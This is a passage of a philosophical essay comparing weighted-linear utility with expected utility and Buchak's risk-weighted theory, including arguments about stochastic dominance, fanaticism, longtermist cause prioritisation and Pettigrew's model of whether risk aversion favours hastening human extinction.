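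If the worst outcome has a utility of zero and there is no best outcome, the weights must never rise with utility, and w(x) × u(x) must never fall. So an outcome with ten times the utility of another must have at least a tenth of the other's weight. The weights 10/(10 + √x) meet both conditions, but the weights 100/(100 + x²) fall too fast. With the latter, a 1% chance of 10 is worth about 0.050, but a 1% chance of 20 only about 0.040.

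Losses cause a bigger problem. Suppose gains still have weights of 10/(10 + √x), and a loss of 1,000 has a weight of 1. A 90% chance of this loss and a 10% chance of nothing is worth −900. Replacing the nothing with a gain of 100 should improve the lottery, but it lowers the value to about −942. The 100 has less weight than the nothing it replaced, so the loss makes up more of the average.

To prevent this, the weight of 100 must be at least 10/11 of the weight of nothing. If the worst loss is a million, the fraction is 0.9999. The worse the worst possible loss is, the closer the weights have to be to equal. If there is no worst possible outcome, a better outcome can never have less weight than a worse one, so the theory can't represent caution by giving bad outcomes extra weight. If there is also no best outcome, the weights can't rise with utility, so they must be constant, which makes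 weighted-linear utility the same as expected utility.

Bottomley and Williamson's theory therefore offers an alternative to expected utility only if utility has an upper or lower limit, or if rationality doesn't require obeying stochastic dominance. The second option looks unattractive, since Neth says that decision theorists generally agree on the principle. Neth reports an experiment in which most participants violated it, but attributes this to imperfect mental shortcuts. They chose a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 over a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. Whether utility has limits is much more controversial.

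### Pettigrew's argument from accurate estimates

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues against the alternatives to orthodox theory in general, but mainly against Buchak's. The premises in a draft of the argument, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), are that people ought to prefer one option to another exactly when they estimate its utility to be higher, and that their estimate of any quantity ought to be its expected value. If both are true, rational people maximize expected utility.

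To support the claim about preference, Pettigrew imagines someone who wants only wine. It would be irrational for them to choose the bottle that they estimate contains less. The claim about estimates relies on a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which the inaccuracy of a set of estimates is the sum of their squared errors. If the estimates aren't the expected values given by any set of probabilities, there is another set of estimates that are, and it is more accurate however things turn out.

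In replying to Pettigrew, Buchak illustrates the theorem with two bets on a fair coin. One pays 100 on heads, the other pays 100 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Each has an expected value of 50, so the squared errors total 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 however the coin lands. Someone with the squared risk function values each bet at 25, for a total of 6,250. With the weights 10/(10 + √x), each bet is worth 33.3 and the total is about 5,556. So Pettigrew's argument also applies to weighted-linear utility, although by this measure its values are less inaccurate than Buchak's.

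Buchak answers that the value of an option is an assessment of how well it serves the person's aims, not an estimate of how it will turn out, and that a cautious person cares more about some errors than others. But Buchak concedes that a follower of the theory can't aim at accurate estimates of value if accuracy has to be defined without reference to how an outcome ranks among the alternatives.

Bottomley and Williamson can avoid this particular problem by multiplying each squared error by the weight of the outcome that occurs. Overestimating a bad outcome then matters more than underestimating a good one by the same amount, and V is the estimate with the smallest expected weighted error. In the coin example, the weighted errors total about 3,333 for weighted-linear values and 3,750 for expected values, whichever way the coin lands. The new measure depends on how good the outcome is, but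 not on its rank.

Pettigrew could object that this no longer measures accuracy. Someone estimating how much wine is in a bottle shouldn't lower the estimate because an empty bottle would be especially disappointing. That seems right, but it moves the disagreement to the premise about preference. If one bottle is certainly half full and the other is equally likely to be full or empty, the estimates are the same, so Pettigrew's premise requires the wine lover to be indifferent between them. A risk-averse person will deny this. The original example is persuasive partly because it leaves out how uncertain each estimate is.

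In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew accommodates Buchak's preferences rather than concluding that they are irrational. The paper assigns utility to an outcome together with the option that produced it, so $1 million from a safe option and $1 million from a gamble can differ in utility. With suitable rules for assigning these utilities, everyone who follows Buchak's theory counts as maximizing expected utility. The same approach works for weighted-linear utility, with each outcome's utility multiplied by its weight and divided by the lottery's average weight. In the Allais example, a sure million then has a utility of 1, and a million won through C has a utility of about 0.36.

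Buchak's objection that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognisable in the person's preferences also applies here. Subtracting 2 from all the original utilities changes no preference between lotteries. But the sure million now has a utility of −1 and the million won through C about −0.36, so their order has reversed. If there is a fact about which of these the person would rather have, the redescription can't capture it. Pettigrew's method may still let someone call these preferences orthodox, but it gives no reason to think they are irrational.

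## Tiny probabilities, the far future and human extinction

Bottomley and Williamson mention neither fanaticism nor longtermism in their abstract, and the applications discussed here come from other people. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure and improve the long-run future. The two are connected because any one project is very unlikely to prevent human extinction, but the benefit could be enormous if it did. The case for such projects therefore depends on how far the size of a benefit can make up for its low probability.

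Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes someone with $2,000 to give to charity. They could spend it on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Maximizing expected value favours the research however small that chance is, and still does if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

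### How large the prize has to be

Suppose that utility equals value and that nothing is the worst outcome. Someone must choose between a sure good and a one-in-a-million chance of a prize. The table shows roughly how large the prize must be before they take the chance, using the same risk function and weights as before:

| Sure good | Expected utility | Buchak, r(p) = p² | Weighted-linear, w(x) = 10/(10 + √x) |
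|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

Buchak's figures follow from r(10⁻⁶) = 10⁻¹². In the weighted-linear case, a prize X beats a sure 1 when its weighted gain exceeds the weighted shortfall from getting nothing:

10⁻⁶ × w(X) × (X − 1) > 0.999999 × 1.

For large X, w(X) × X is close to 10√X, so √X must be about 100,000. The weighted-linear chooser accepts more risk than Buchak's chooser when the sure option is worth 1, and less when it is worth 1,000.

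Both choosers are still fanatics. In Buchak's theory, a chance p of X is worth r(p) × X, so whenever r(p) is above zero, a large enough prize beats any given sure good. Wilkinson notes that the theory avoids fanaticism if the risk function is zero for some nonzero probabilities. In weighted-linear utility theory, if w(x) × u(x) grows without limit, as it does in the table, a large enough prize always beats the sure good. If the product never exceeds some limit K, and getting nothing has a weight of 1, then a chance p of any prize is worth at most pK/(1 − p).

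The weights 100/(100 + x) have this property, with K = 100. A one-in-a-million chance is then never worth more than about 0.0001, however large the prize. These weights also satisfy stochastic dominance, so the theory can avoid fanaticism without violating it. But with these weights the theory matches expected utility with a curved utility function, so someone who maximizes expected utility can avoid fanaticism in the same way.

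This way of avoiding fanaticism is less useful if things can also go very badly. Suppose the worst possible outcome is −M. Stochastic dominance then requires w(X) × (X + M) to be at least M, because replacing a payoff of 0 with X mustn't worsen a lottery that will almost certainly yield −M. So a chance p of a large enough prize beats any sure good smaller than pM/(1 − p). If M is 10¹⁹, a one-in-a-million chance can beat a sure good of almost 10¹³. Someone with these preferences isn't strictly a fanatic, but would act like one in most choices.

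### What it costs to refuse

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. The simplest argument starts with saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better, and saving vastly more with probability 0.999998 seems better still. We can repeat this step until the chance of saving anyone is as small as we like. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, then a tiny chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain.

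Someone with the weights 100/(100 + x) refuses at the second step. Once 10 billion lives are at stake, they won't accept another one-in-a-million drop in the probability of success for any number of additional lives. This refusal is hard to defend, but Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to accept than fanaticism.

A second argument, which bears more directly on Bottomley and Williamson, is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either react absurdly to tiny differences in probability or violate Scale Independence. Scale Independence is the principle that multiplying every value by the same positive number never changes which option is better. Stakes-sensitive attitudes violate it whether or not the person is a fanatic. For example, with the weights 10/(10 + √x), an even chance of 100 is better than a sure 30, but a sure 3,000 is better than an even chance of 10,000.

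Wilkinson finds such reversals implausible for moral value, since an additional life is worth the same however many others there are. The scale on which we measure value is also arbitrary, so the size of the numbers shouldn't matter. Bottomley and Williamson can reply that the weights belong to outcomes, so changing the scale changes nothing. This reply works, but it requires the chooser to know more about outcomes than how their values compare, and Wilkinson objects to that too. The dispute is therefore over a feature that Bottomley and Williamson count in the theory's favour.

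The third argument adapts an objection from population ethics, that what we ought to do now shouldn't depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which we can't affect. Yet with these weights, someone in an otherwise empty world prefers a sure 40 to a 50% chance of 100, which is worth 33.3 to them. If the world already contains 10,000 units of value, the same gamble adds about 49.9, so they take it. They could avoid this by applying the weights only to the difference their own action makes, as Rethink Priorities does.

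### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, recalls that Rethink Priorities began this work in the fall of 2023. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford explain the organisation's reasons. They worry that maximizing expected value would commit it to spending everything on projects that will almost certainly fail, but every alternative gives up some plausible axiom. They think a person would need to be very confident in one theory, possibly more than 90%, before ignoring the others. So they planned to calculate results under several theories and look for options that do well across them.

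Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities compares how much good $1,000 might do in different causes. It sets the background utility of the world at zero, partly because estimating the real figure seemed intractable. The existential risk projects are either "risky" or "conservative". The risky ones have higher expected value but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The projects' effects last 100 to 1,000 years in the near-term versions and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the long-term versions.

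The table gives some of Duffy's results in orders of magnitude. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The middle column applies Buchak's formula to the difference a donation makes.

| Project | Expected value | Buchak's formula, moderate caution | Weighted-linear, moderate caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential risk project | 5 | −5 | −5 |
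| Long-term conservative existential risk project | 4 | −3 | −2 |
| Near-term risky existential risk project | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two cautious columns are almost identical, so the case against existential risk projects holds under either weighted-linear utility or Buchak's formula. It depends much more on what the donor is cautious about. When Duffy applied Buchak's formula to the state of the whole world instead, the long-term risky project scored 4, because preventing catastrophe also protects against the worst outcomes. Clatterbuck likewise reports that risk-averse models sometimes favour existential risk work more strongly than expected value does, and sometimes favour global health.

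Davis and Wildeford say that neither theory logically eliminates fanaticism, although weighted-linear utility tends to give long shots negative values in practice. Weighted-linear utility doesn't eliminate fanaticism in general, but it does if the weights put a limit on w(x) × u(x). Duffy's existential risk projects come out negative because they might make a catastrophe more likely, not because success is unlikely. If a project can only succeed or do nothing, its weighted average can't fall below zero, however small the chance of success.

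Duffy describes the theory as giving extra weight to outcomes in proportion to how bad they are. Stochastic dominance restricts how quickly that weight can grow. If the worst possible harm is M, a harm of h can have at most M/(M − h) times the weight of having no effect. A harm half as bad as the worst can therefore have up to twice the weight, but one a thousandth as bad as the worst can have only about 1.001 times.

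An existential risk project that backfires could deprive billions of people of thousands of years of life, which is far more harm than a cage-free campaign for hens could do. If the same weights apply to every project, caution should therefore barely change the value of cage-free campaigns. Yet at the highest level of caution Duffy tested, these campaigns came out worse than doing nothing, even though they did good in the vast majority of simulations. Weights that steep probably violate stochastic dominance. The results for existential risk are less vulnerable to this problem, because stochastic dominance does not limit the weight of the very worst harm.

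In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, using a model that treats attitudes to risk as a key uncertainty. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* starts with a risk-neutral worldview and then shows how other inputs change the allocation.

### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

Caution about the state of the world doesn't always favour preventing extinction, because survival might turn out terribly. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, builds a model with four possible futures:

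| Future | Utility | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. In the long futures, about 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. A donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction less likely, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion.

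The Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units. For comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000 years of life. But under Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is best and the Happy Future Fund is worst. This risk function drastically reduces the weight of the happy future, even though it looks moderate in valuing an even chance of 100 at about 35. It treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best outcome as a chance of about 1 in 32 million, while it weights the miserable future at 1.5 times its probability. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, despite being a hundred times less likely.

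Weighted-linear utility gives a different result. All three options are mixtures of extinction with the same lottery over the other futures, which we can call survival. By Betweenness, if survival is better than extinction, a larger chance of survival is always better, and if it is worse, a larger chance is always worse. So the donor only has to compare survival with extinction. Using the probabilities in the table, extinction is better only if

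w(miserable) > 100 × w(happy) + 0.1 × w(mediocre).

Stochastic dominance limits the mediocre future to at most about twice the weight of the happy one, so the last term hardly matters. The miserable future must have a little over 100 times the weight of the happy one, because the happy future is assumed to be 100 times as likely. For someone who thought it only ten times as likely, the required ratio of weights would be about ten.

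A ratio of 100 is far more extreme than caution about everyday gambles suggests. Pettigrew's chooser values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 35, which requires giving the outcome of getting nothing less than twice the weight of getting 100. Weighted-linear theory allows caution to grow with the stakes, so a person could still prefer extinction, but only if the weights rose very steeply near the worst outcome. The miserable future would need at least 50 times the weight of extinction, while a future half as miserable could have at most twice the weight of extinction. A person might believe that misery on this scale deserves such a weight, but they would have to defend that belief directly, whereas in Buchak's theory ordinary caution about coin flips is enough to justify preferring extinction.

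Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't cautious. In one example, a climber leads seven others who are roped together. Three of the eight would rather descend than risk serious injury, and five would rather go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, and concludes that when a choice could harm others, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction, though, and leaves open whether we should instead reject the longtermist's values.

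Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case, that the leader shouldn't impose a serious risk of harm without consent. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist, and so what attitudes to risk they will have. Suppose a child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, while a different child born later would certainly be satisfied but would grow up to love risk. If we judge by the attitude of the child we have, then in either case we should have had the other one. Replacing Buchak's risk functions with weights wouldn't remove this puzzle.

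Their last objection is the most damaging to the practical conclusion. Even someone who cares above all about avoiding a miserable future has better options than extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. Moving probability from the miserable future to a good one is better than moving the same amount to extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion, so working directly against that future wouldn't have to achieve much to match it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that hastening extinction would probably require violence, which could make a miserable future more likely.

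### Whether repetition removes caution

These comparisons treat each choice as if it stood alone. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that we should think about the whole series of choices that a decision is part of. In a long series, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so all but the most cautious people would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

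Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* tests this reasoning on expected utility with a curved utility function and on Buchak's theory. In one example, a donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Someone with the squared risk function prefers the sure cure if they choose once, but prefers the gamble if they will make the same choice at least 11 times. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of value prefers the gamble only if they will make the choice more than 2,540 times.

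Weighted-linear utility behaves similarly. With the weights 10/(10 + √x), a single gamble is worth about 0.51 cures, but gambling becomes the better policy after roughly 4,400 repetitions. This happens with any weights that satisfy stochastic dominance, provided that the worst outcome is getting nothing and the two options differ in expected value. Such weights can't fall faster than in inverse proportion to the total, and with enough repetitions the total becomes so predictable that differences in weight stop mattering. Weights that fall exponentially would keep a person equally cautious however many times the gamble is repeated, but they violate stochastic dominance once the totals become large.

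Wilkinson nevertheless concludes that risk aversion still matters, because the agreement with expected value has important exceptions, which also apply to weighted-linear utility. A person whose weights fall as outcomes improve always prefers a sure total to a risky one with the same expected value, however often they repeat the choice. A long series of small choices also has little effect on how they make a very large one. Suppose someone with the weights above expects to face 10,000 coin flips, each for 2 or nothing, and must also choose between a sure 500,000 and an even chance of 2 million. The large gamble adds only about 143,000 to the value of their prospects, so they take the sure amount. Decisions about human survival are likely to be similarly large compared with a person's other choices.

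A more ambitious version of the argument applies even to decisions made only once. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, starts from evidential decision theory, on which people should consider what their choice indicates as well as what it causes. The universe probably contains vast numbers of decision-makers who resemble us and face similar choices. If I take a gamble, that is evidence that many of them do too. Since distant benefits matter morally as much as nearby ones, I should evaluate the gamble as if it were repeated many times, and so choose by expected value.

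Wilkinson applies the argument to the same two theories, but it also seems to apply to weighted-linear utility. High stakes are no longer an exception, because the other decision-makers face equally high stakes. If the choices can cause harm and there is no limit on the number of decision-makers, there is no worst possible total, so stochastic dominance rules out giving bad outcomes extra weight.

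Someone could avoid this result by rejecting evidential decision theory. They could also apply the weights only to what they cause, as Rethink Priorities' approach suggests. But then they would care who causes a benefit, which fits poorly with the impartial concern that motivates longtermism.
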